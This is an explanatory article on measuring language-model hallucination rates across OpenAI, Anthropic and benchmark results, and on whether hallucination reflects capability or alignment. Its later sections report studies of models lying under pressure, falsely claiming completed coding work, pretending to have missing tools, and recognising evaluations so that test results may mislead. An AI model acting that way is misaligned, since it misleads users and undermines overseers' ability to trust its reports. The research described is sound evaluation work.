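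The size of the improvement also depends on which older model GPT-5.2 is compared with. stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying a Mashable report, lists average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. These appear to be shares of responses without browsing, because the 12.7% matches OpenAI's table. If so, GPT-5.2's rate without browsing was 35% lower than GPT-5's. With browsing, it was 21% lower, according to Aigazine's figures. GPT-5.1 had done better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it, so the browsing test that OpenAI advertised shows a larger improvement over GPT-5.1 than over GPT-5.

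The sources also give slightly different figures for GPT-5.2 itself, 5.8% or 6.1% with search and 10.9% or 12.0% without it. Different reasoning settings may be the cause. Slashdot's *GPT-5.2 Arrives as OpenAI Scrambles To Respond To Gemini 3's Gains* reports another figure from OpenAI, 38% fewer hallucinations than GPT-5.1 on tests of factual accuracy, but it is unclear which tests.

Press reports tend to call all of these numbers "hallucination rates", which makes them easy to confuse. For example, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 12.7% of o3's claims were false when it could browse, and in December that 12.7% of GPT-5.1's answers had errors when it couldn't search.

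OpenAI reported a small improvement without search, but GPT-5.2 gave more wrong answers than GPT-5.1 on AA-Omniscience. Both results can be right, since few ChatGPT users ask for the specialist details that AA-Omniscience tests. A model that guesses more readily on those details may do no worse on ordinary requests.

### Questions about missing images

A model can also invent an answer when the material it needs is missing. OpenAI tests for this by removing the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 gave a deceptive response to 87% of these questions and gpt-5-thinking to 9%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, so the test closely resembled its training.

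The improvement didn't last. In December, OpenAI divided the questions according to how strictly they prescribed the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. A model told to output only an integer can't report that the chart is missing without breaking that instruction. This explains the gap between GPT-5.2's two rates, but not the rise from 34% for GPT-5.1 to 54% for GPT-5.2 on questions that allowed such a reply. GPT-5.2 invented answers about missing images more often than GPT-5.1, although its error rate on ordinary prompts was lower. The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret, because in December OpenAI described the measure as whether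 the model attempts an answer, which may be broader than counting deceptive responses.

The GPT-5 card also reports results on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no answer. gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%. OpenAI does not report how often either model declined a question it could have answered.

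### From typical conversations to difficult ones

In 2026 OpenAI moved away from prompts meant to represent ordinary use. That spring, GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default ChatGPT model. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, according to the company, the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on "high-stakes" prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both figures are relative, so neither shows how often the model is wrong. A fall of 52.5% could be from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%.

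OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, uses only conversations in which users flagged an error. It measures whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August with updated versions of the GPT-5.6 models, tests three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, flagged conversations, and high-stakes questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes back to the flagged conversations and the two measures from July.

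This table collects the main comparisons. A dash means that the tool setting is unclear.

| Model and date | Compared with | Prompts | Browsing or search | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | o3 | Representative ChatGPT conversations | On | False claims 12.7% → 4.5% |
| gpt-5-main, August 2025 | GPT-4o | Representative ChatGPT conversations | On | False claims 12.9% → 9.6% |
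| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | o3 | SimpleQA | Off | Wrong answers 46% → 40% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT queries | On | Answers with errors 8.8% → 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT queries | Off | Answers with errors 12.7% → 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | — | 52.5% fewer false claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | — | 37.3% fewer false claims |
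| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | — | Slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, flagged, high-stakes | — | About 60% lower error rates on all three |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, flagged, high-stakes | — | Over 60% lower on high-stakes, about 30% on the others |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | — | Substantially fewer errors |

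The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are only a month apart. Both documents include flagged conversations, so the type of prompt probably doesn't explain why the reported improvement rose from slight to about 60%. The August result was for an updated version of Sol, which OpenAI compared with the Instant model it was replacing in ChatGPT instead of with GPT-5.5. A weaker comparison model could account for much of the difference.

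The response-level measure also changed. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, a response counted toward the error rate if it had at least one major error. In the 2026 cards, any factual error is enough, which would raise the rate even if the models and prompts had stayed the same.

### What flagged conversations can show

OpenAI warns readers to expect much higher error rates on flagged conversations than in ordinary use. The test is useful for comparing models because it concentrates on requests where they are likely to fail, but the way OpenAI selects the conversations can favor a newer model. Suppose two models each get 10% of requests wrong, mostly different ones. A developer collects the requests that the older model got wrong and gives them to both. The older model might fail on half of them again, and the newer one on perhaps 15%. The newer model's error rate on this test would be less than a third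 of the older one's, although the two are equally accurate overall.

The effect of this selection on OpenAI's results depends on which models made the errors that users flagged. OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of its "prior models". If those models are older than both models being compared, the selection gives neither an obvious advantage.

An even narrower measure is how often a model repeats an error that a user has flagged. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so in some conversations it probably avoided the known mistake and made another. GPT-6 Astra clearly improved on both measures, especially at very low reasoning settings. Neither measure covers errors that users didn't notice, which may be more harmful.

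For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also tried to predict behavior in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply, had Sol write a new one, and used an automatic judge to label problems. It used only conversations without images or other media, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. Sol was about 10% less likely to conceal uncertainty than GPT-5.5 was in the same simulation. The card also implies that Sol fabricated facts somewhat more often, but OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low and the judge as less precise for this category.

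To test the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had done. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. That error is large compared with a 10% change, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of it. In principle, the method could estimate how often ChatGPT's users receive a false statement, which the tests on flagged conversations can't do. But labels such as "concealed uncertainty" and "fabricated facts" don't cover honest mistakes.

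### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations because the conversations are private. They also can't tell whether a new set of prompts is harder than the last one, or whether the grader has become stricter. LongFact, FActScore and SimpleQA are easier to check, since their questions are public and the GPT-5 card includes the grading instructions for the first two. Outsiders can partly check Google's FACTS Grounding, because half of its examples are public.

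Independent tests of the latest models can show whether they improved, as OpenAI claims they did. OpenAI's result for Astra on flagged conversations agrees with Artificial Analysis's finding that Astra guesses much less than GPT-5.6 Sol when answering from memory. But a test of memory can't confirm how large the improvement is for someone using ChatGPT with browsing on.

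## How a changed test changes the rate

A tester can double or halve a model's hallucination rate by changing the conditions of the test and leaving the model alone. Published results include several cases:

| What the tester changed | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a prompt that asks for caution | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Untruthful answers on TruthfulQA | 80% → 42% |
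| Added web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average hallucination rate on HalluHard | 60% → 30% |
| Switched on reasoning | GPT-5.1 | Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience | 64% → 32% |
| Used different judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Summaries with unsupported statements | 14.3% → 3.1% |

These changes match the largest improvements between successive models. For example, errors on AA-Omniscience fell from about 37% with GPT-5.6 Sol to about 19% with GPT-6 Astra.

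### Instructions, web access and reasoning effort

Replacing a prompt that requires an answer with an instruction that it is better to admit not knowing will probably lower the error rate, even for the same model. The required answer format can also affect the rate. GPT-5.2 invented answers about missing charts far more often when the question prescribed a strict format.

Web access can turn a test of memory into a test of reading. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with thinking got 55% right without the web and 95% with it. A reader who didn't know that web access differed might mistake this gap for a difference between model generations.

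Raising a model's reasoning effort can improve its score on one measure and worsen it on another. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 had higher accuracy at high effort than at low effort, but also a higher conditional hallucination rate. Its error rate, calculated from these two measures, was about 48% at both settings.

### How testers choose the questions

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester keeps only the 500 or so that it gets wrong. On a second run, the model will get about 250 of those right. Its accuracy on the selected questions rises from 0% to 50%, though the model is the same.

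OpenAI required that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answer most SimpleQA questions incorrectly. This makes those two models look worse compared with later models than they would if the questions had been chosen without them. TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience also used existing models to select questions.

Testers also remove questions that have become too easy. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed these "saturated" questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. The total fell from 6,000 to 3,000. Most models' net scores also fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of saturated questions, not to any decline in the models.

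The effect differs between measures. This example removes 2,400 questions, all of which an imaginary model had answered correctly:

| | All 6,000 questions | Remaining 3,600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,600 (60%) | 1,200 (33%) |
| Wrong | 1,200 (20%) | 1,200 (33%) |
| Abstained | 1,200 (20%) | 1,200 (33%) |
| Net score | 40 | 0 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

Removing only correct answers lowers the net score by 40 points and raises the error rate by 13. The conditional rate leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't change. Vectara's new articles, by contrast, changed the length and difficulty of the whole task.

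Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't fit this pattern. Its accuracy was 67% on the first version in September and 68% on version 1.1 in November, and its net score rose from 43 to 46. The published counts imply that Artificial Analysis removed at least 2,400 questions besides the 600 public ones. If Fable 5.1 had answered all of those 2,400 correctly, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 41%. Corrections to questions are unlikely to explain the 27-point difference between that and 68%. Perhaps the company ran the model with different settings, or many of the questions it removed were ones that Fable 5.1 still got wrong.

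### Wrong reference answers

When the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer counts as hallucinating. To check how common this is in SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions. The answers matched the references 94.4% of the time. About half of the mismatches came from that person's or the grader's mistakes, and the rest from the questions themselves, so the researchers estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

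Faulty questions hardly affect the measured error rate of a model that gets 40% of the questions wrong. But GPT-5 with search gets only 4.9% wrong, and faulty questions could account for more than half of those errors.

Other tests have far more faulty questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found that the share of invalid questions in widely used tests ranged from 2% for the mathematics questions in MMLU to 42% for GSM8K.

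In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled sources that disagreed, revised the grader's instructions and chose harder questions. Correcting the reference answers should raise a good model's score, but harder questions should lower it, so a score on the new set doesn't measure how much errors in the old answers had lowered the model's score.

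Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on SimpleQA Verified, with an F1 score of 55.6. F1 combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct. GPT-5 scored lower than Gemini, while OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking on the original SimpleQA work out to an F1 of about 56.4. GPT-5's score therefore seems to have fallen slightly on the cleaner test, though different settings might also explain so small a difference.

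### Mistakes by the grader

Suppose a grader catches a share *s* of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags a share *f* of the sound ones. If the true error rate is *e*, the grader will report

measured rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong answers (*s*) and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones (*f*). A model that is wrong 10% of the time then gets a measured rate of 13.5%, and a successor that is wrong 5% of the time gets 9.25%. The true rate has halved, but the measured rate has fallen by less than a third, and more than half of the successor's flagged answers are false alarms. A grader that was good enough for older models can therefore make the improvement in newer ones look much smaller than it is.

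Changing the grader also affects some models' rates more than others. When Vectara had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the same summaries instead of its classifier, the gap between DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's hallucination rates shrank from nearly 13 percentage points to under 2. GPT-4o was judging its own summaries, but R1's rate was almost as low with the one pair of judges that didn't include GPT-4o.

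AA-Omniscience has had three graders. Artificial Analysis replaced the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview because the older model was being withdrawn. In August 2026 the company switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna because it agreed strongly with human judgments. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this change had a small effect, moving most models by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking.

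The index offers limited reassurance about hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience accuracy made up 8% of it at the time, and one minus the conditional rate made up 4%, so a 20-point change in a model's conditional rate would have moved the index by only 0.8 points. The update also changed the graders of two other tests and revised a third test, so the index can't show what happened to AA-Omniscience alone.

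### Gemini 4 Argon at 15% and at 4%

Gemini 4 Argon's conditional rate was reportedly about 15% on the first version of AA-Omniscience. On version 1.1 it was 4%. Sampling error on the new test is about 1 point for this model, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The test changed, but the grader probably stayed the same, because Google announced Argon at the end of September, after the switch to GPT-5.6 Luna, which also grades version 1.1. Removing saturated questions can't have had much effect either, because it leaves the conditional rate nearly unchanged.

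Correcting faulty reference answers could lower the error rate, especially for a model that rarely guesses, because faulty questions make up more of its apparent errors. If Argon's accuracy was about 50% on both versions of the test, its error rate fell from 7.5% to 2% of all questions. Faulty references alone could explain that drop only if they affected about one in ten of the questions Argon attempted, roughly three times the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA.

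New questions on which Argon abstains more readily, or a change in the model or its settings, could account for some of the rest. The November leaderboard lists Argon at high reasoning effort, but it is unclear which setting produced the earlier figure or whether Google had updated the model in between. An update can change the rate noticeably, as with the two versions of Grok 4.20 that Artificial Analysis listed at 22% and 17%. Because it is unclear which of these causes mattered most, the fall from 15% to 4% shouldn't count as a measured improvement in Argon.

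### Test questions in the training data

If a model has memorized some of a test's answers, its score rises without any improvement on other questions. Suppose it would otherwise get 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong. Memorizing 5% of the test raises its accuracy to 52.5% and lowers its error rate to 38%. Memorizing half of it raises accuracy to 75% and lowers the error rate to 20%. The effect of a small leak is therefore hard to notice, but the effect of a large one can be mistaken for the improvement from a new generation of model.

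The clearest measured case of a changed test changing the rate is indirect. Gemini 1.5 Pro got its very high TruthfulQA score with some of the test's own examples in its prompt, which is different from having trained on them.

Keeping some questions private allows a better check for memorization. At the launch of AA-Omniscience v1.1, models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones. This is limited evidence against memorization, because Artificial Analysis had replaced the questions published with the first version, and models had had little chance to train on the new ones. The result is more useful as a baseline. If later models do clearly better on the public questions than on the private ones, memorization will be a likely reason.

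### Sampling error

A test is a sample of the questions someone could ask, so its results would vary somewhat with a different sample. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions wrong, the 95% interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A 10% error rate measured on 1,000 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

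| Number of questions | Margin at a 1% error rate | Margin at 10% | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.6 points | ±1.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 3,000 | ±0.4 points | ±1.1 points | ±1.8 points |
| 6,000 | ±0.3 points | ±0.8 points | ±1.3 points |

For the conditional hallucination rate, *n* is only the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon failed to answer about 1,230 of the 3,000 questions correctly, so its 11% rate has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

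Comparing two models adds the uncertainty of both. If an old model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and a new one gets 80 of a different 1,000 wrong, the difference is 2 points with a margin of 2.5, which could be chance. If both answer the same questions, the tester can ignore those on which they agree. Suppose 70 questions defeat both models, 30 defeat only the old one and 10 only the new one. The difference is still 2 points, but the margin is now

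1.96 × √(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)²/1,000)/1,000 = 1.2 points

so the improvement is probably real. Publishing the result for each question, and not just the totals, lets others do this calculation.

These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. They leave out grader bias, which marking more answers does not reduce. Answers can also vary from run to run, because testers usually run reasoning models with some randomness in word choice. Artificial Analysis asks each AA-Omniscience question once.

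### Comparing two generations fairly

To compare two models fairly, a tester should run the old model again instead of copying its published score. Both models should get the same questions, the same instructions about when to abstain, and the same web access. The questions should be new or private, and the tester should choose them without seeing either model's answers. Results from different OpenAI system cards don't meet these conditions, because the prompts changed between cards.

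Reasoning effort is harder to match because companies define their settings differently, and "high" may mean more computation in the newer model. Testing each model at several settings and reporting the computation used at each would show whether the new model is better with similar computation or only with more.

The same grader should then mark both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and people should check a sample of both the answers marked correct and those marked wrong. The results should give the shares of correct answers, partially correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, since one rate alone may not show a change in the others. For long answers, the results should also give the number of claims.

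When a test changes, its maker can run the same models on both versions to see how far each model's score moved, as Artificial Analysis did for the net scores on AA-Omniscience v1 and v1.1. A single correction for all models would be wrong if some scores fell and Fable 5.1's rose. Once a company withdraws an old model, nobody can run it on new questions, but testers who kept its old answers can still mark them again with the new grader.

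## Alignment progress or capability progress

Even on a fair test, a newer model can make fewer errors for several reasons. It may have learned more facts, estimate better which of its answers are right, or be more likely to express uncertainty instead of stating a guess as fact. Learning more facts is a gain in capability. Expressing uncertainty more readily looks more like a gain in alignment, which roughly means how well a model does what its users and developers intend. Better estimates of which answers are right could count as either.

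Suppose an old model answers all of 100 questions and gets half of them right. Here are three possible successors:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Knows more | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Abstains more | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Abstains more and judges its answers better | 48 | 12 | 40 | 23% |

The last two models abstain equally often, so the difference of 8 errors between them comes from better judgment alone. All three successors have a lower error rate than the old model.

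### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it believes what it states, and undeluded if what it believes is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. A system can be honest without being truthful. For example, a model whose training data end before an election may name the wrong president and believe it. A system that has no beliefs and says nothing satisfies all three definitions, so Evans and colleagues add that developers must also aim for systems that say something useful.

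Hallucination tests compare answers with the world or a document, so they measure truthfulness. Evans and colleagues think truthfulness is a better standard than honesty for regulating AI, partly because nobody has to work out what a system believes. They also worry about "strategic delusion", in which a system that developers reward for both honesty and false statements could come to believe the falsehoods.

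"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. A made-up birthday would usually be negligent, but an error repeated in every available source would not. Even a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could violate this standard if the system expresses much more confidence than that.

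Whether a guess is dishonest depends on the definition of dishonesty. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so it can hardly have believed all of them. Under the definition in *Truthful AI*, at least two of its answers were therefore dishonest. A weaker definition counts an answer as dishonest only if the model believes it is false. Under that definition, the answers were not dishonest if the model had no belief about the date, but arguably were if it assigned each date a probability of 1 in 365. Much of the disagreement over whether hallucination is an alignment problem concerns such cases, where the model has no settled belief to report or contradict.

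### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's value on that combination is its capability score. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 4.58 and Llama 2 7B scored −1.86. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores.

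Next they compared how the capability score and each safety test ranked the models. The Spearman correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. Higher safety scores mean better behavior in every row below. For the two calibration measures, they used accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU instead of the capability score.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
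|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration, by calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resistance to sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% |

The capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA ranked these models much as another capability test would. Ren, Basart and colleagues conclude that for chat models, TruthfulQA is close to a relabeled measure of accuracy.

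The two calibration results differ because the Brier score includes more than calibration. If *q* is a model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right when it states that confidence, then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *q*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared calibration error. The second depends on how accurate the model is and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as progress in calibration when the model had only learned more facts. The score is still useful for comparing training methods on a single model, but a gain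 there can also come from either term.

A correlation between models doesn't show what caused the scores to rise. Companies that spend the most on computation may also do the most post-training, and post-training could be what raises TruthfulQA scores. But TruthfulQA scores also had a 69.7% correlation with capability among base models, which have had no post-training, so post-training can explain only part of the result.

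A more serious limitation is that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA makes the model pick an answer, so it can't measure whether the model would have admitted ignorance. *Safetywashing* is therefore good evidence that one kind of truthfulness score followed capability in the models of 2024, but it provides little evidence about abstention. On AA-Omniscience, larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower conditional rates.

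Such correlations can also change as new models arrive. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of how safely AI agents behave. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.45 for the first 21 models and −0.16 after 19 more were added. Among models from the same company, it averaged close to zero. The result is a reason not to assume a correlation from 2024 still holds, although these tests don't measure hallucination.

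### Measuring honesty separately

Several of the same researchers then built a test that scores accuracy and honesty separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples, each about a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it about the claim three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions. If the model's answers agree, they count as its belief. A different prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false. These prompts avoid obvious fiction and don't mention "new evidence", which might change what the model believes. A second language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares these answers.

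A model's statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Accuracy depends only on whether the belief is true. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs don't count as lies, and the honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, including defending an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics and continuing a draft that already contains false claims. Some prompts test whether the model lies to its user, while others test whether it will help produce material that could mislead someone else. The second kind differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which the user wants the truth and doesn't get it.

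Ren, Agarwal and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

Part of that negative relation may come from the scoring. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, and a model can only lie, in MASK's sense, about something it believes. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 60% of the claims and a large one about 90%, and each lies about half of the claims on which it has a belief. Their lie rates are 30% and 45% of all claims, although they are equally honest when they have a belief. A normalized score that counts only the claims on which a model has a belief avoids this problem.

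Evasion also raises the honesty score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but none of the models shown was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude's results were evasions or missing beliefs.

The automatic grading seems accurate enough to detect large differences. It matched human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When a follow-up question removed the pressure, GPT-4o's own account of whether it had lied matched the grading 83.6% of the time.

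DeepSeek's V3 and R1 differ less in knowledge because DeepSeek built both from the same base model, but V3 lied in 53.5% of cases and R1 in 42.9%. This fits Ren, Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that honesty depends largely on design choices and fine-tuning.

### Honesty scores in 2026

Later results also show large differences in honesty that model size doesn't explain. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% on MASK, while most other models in the comparison scored around 45%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that honesty varied between model families even at similar size and accuracy.

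Researchers have also raised a model's honesty score without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three ways of adjusting the internal signals of Llama 3.3 70B while it writes, which raised its score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Such adjustments add few if any facts, so most of the gain must come from how the model uses the knowledge it already has.

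Anthropic's recent models score higher still. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on MASK and two other tests. One measures how often a model rejects a false premise in a question. The other gives the model 500 requests that need a tool it doesn't have, such as one for running code or reading files, and measures how often it avoids pretending to have the tool.

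| Model | Honest on MASK | Rejected the false premise | Didn't pretend to have the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.4% | 56.7% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | 76.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | 80.0% | 84.8% |

Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered 6.5% of the questions correctly on one of two factual tests, whereas Mythos Preview got about 70% right on both. Yet they had the same MASK score, which is strong evidence that honesty under pressure doesn't require wide knowledge.

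The table also suggests that no single one of these tests measures honesty in general. Haiku was the worst of the three at rejecting false premises but far better than Opus 4.6 at admitting that a tool was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 shared the top MASK score of 95.4% but pretended to have the missing tool about two thirds of the time. Rejecting a false premise probably takes more knowledge, since a model has to know that the premise is false, which may explain why Haiku, the small model, did badly on that test.

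*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game as the player who must deceive the others, and found no significant relation. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relation. Winning also takes skill, and the rules require deception, so a model that bluffs well in the game may still be honest with its users.

The same model's willingness to abstain can also vary between tests. On Anthropic's internal set of hard questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right, abstained on 12.9% and got 27.0% wrong, for a conditional rate of about 68%. On questions in 12 languages, it abstained on 55.2% and got 12.1% wrong, for a conditional rate of about 18%.

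### The case for calling it alignment

Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose wants the correct dose or a warning that the chatbot doesn't have the answer. If a model has internal signs that it lacks the answer but states a dose anyway, it fails the user despite having the ability to do better. Ferrando and colleagues found such signs in a base model, before any post-training. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that guesses freely on that benchmark is also failing to follow an instruction.

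The size of recent changes supports this view. Models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different conditional rates, and developers can change the rate by changing what they reward. If a company can choose how often its model presents a guess as fact, a high rate reflects that choice as well as the limits of the technology.

OpenAI gives another reason in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which is that a model that misreports its own work is harder for people to supervise. OpenAI also regards such deception as a plausible sign that the model puts finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations. This reasoning applies most clearly to claims about the model's own actions, such as a false report that the tests have passed, and not to errors like a wrong album date, which don't interfere with supervision.

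*Truthful AI* (Evans et al.) defines an AI lie as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth, whatever the system believes. A reward for correct answers selects the guess most likely to be true, so a guessed birthday isn't a lie in this sense. If the reward comes from people who can't check a claim, training can select whatever convinces them. An invented quotation or a false claim to have run code fits the definition better, but confirming this would require knowing how the developer trained the model.

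### Why abstention may still be capability

To abstain on the right questions, a model has to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and this self-knowledge may itself be a capability. A student has to learn something about a subject before she can list the topics she hasn't mastered. In the hypothetical example above, better judgment prevented 8 errors with no change in how often the model abstained. MASK found that larger models give more consistent answers, which also suggests that scale may help, since a model can detect gaps in its knowledge more easily if its answers are stable elsewhere.

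Raising a model's threshold for answering doesn't always make it more honest. A model that answers when it is 60% sure, and says so, is as honest as one that answers only when it is 90% sure. A company may raise the threshold because its customers dislike errors. That counts as alignment in the sense of doing what users want, but it doesn't show that the model has become more honest.

A model may also learn to abstain only on questions that look like a test. GPT-5 was much better than o3 at admitting that a chart was missing after OpenAI trained it on similar tasks, but GPT-5.2 often failed when the question required a strict format. Opus 4.5's results show a similar gap between avoiding statements that contradict its beliefs and avoiding invented tool output. A low conditional rate on AA-Omniscience is therefore stronger evidence about short factual questions than about anything else.

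This question is harder to settle when models can recognize tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests without being better aligned. A model could in principle abstain when it suspects it is being tested on facts and guess in ordinary conversations. Astra made fewer errors on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

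### How OpenAI and Anthropic classify it

OpenAI's card for Astra has separate chapters called "Hallucinations" and "Alignment". The hallucinations chapter contains only the results on flagged conversations. The alignment chapter includes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but has no search tool. OpenAI measures how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

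The search test requires much less knowledge of the world than a factual question does. The evidence that the search failed is in the model's context, so a gap in training data can't explain why a model doesn't mention the failure. The model may still have overlooked it, so the omission isn't necessarily deliberate. The ratio also doesn't show how common the problem is, because 50% against 5% and 1% against 0.1% are both tenfold differences.

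A related test measures how often models make false claims about their coding work, such as saying they completed or checked something when they hadn't. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such claims and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage deception in its products, so neither result shows how often users encounter the behavior.

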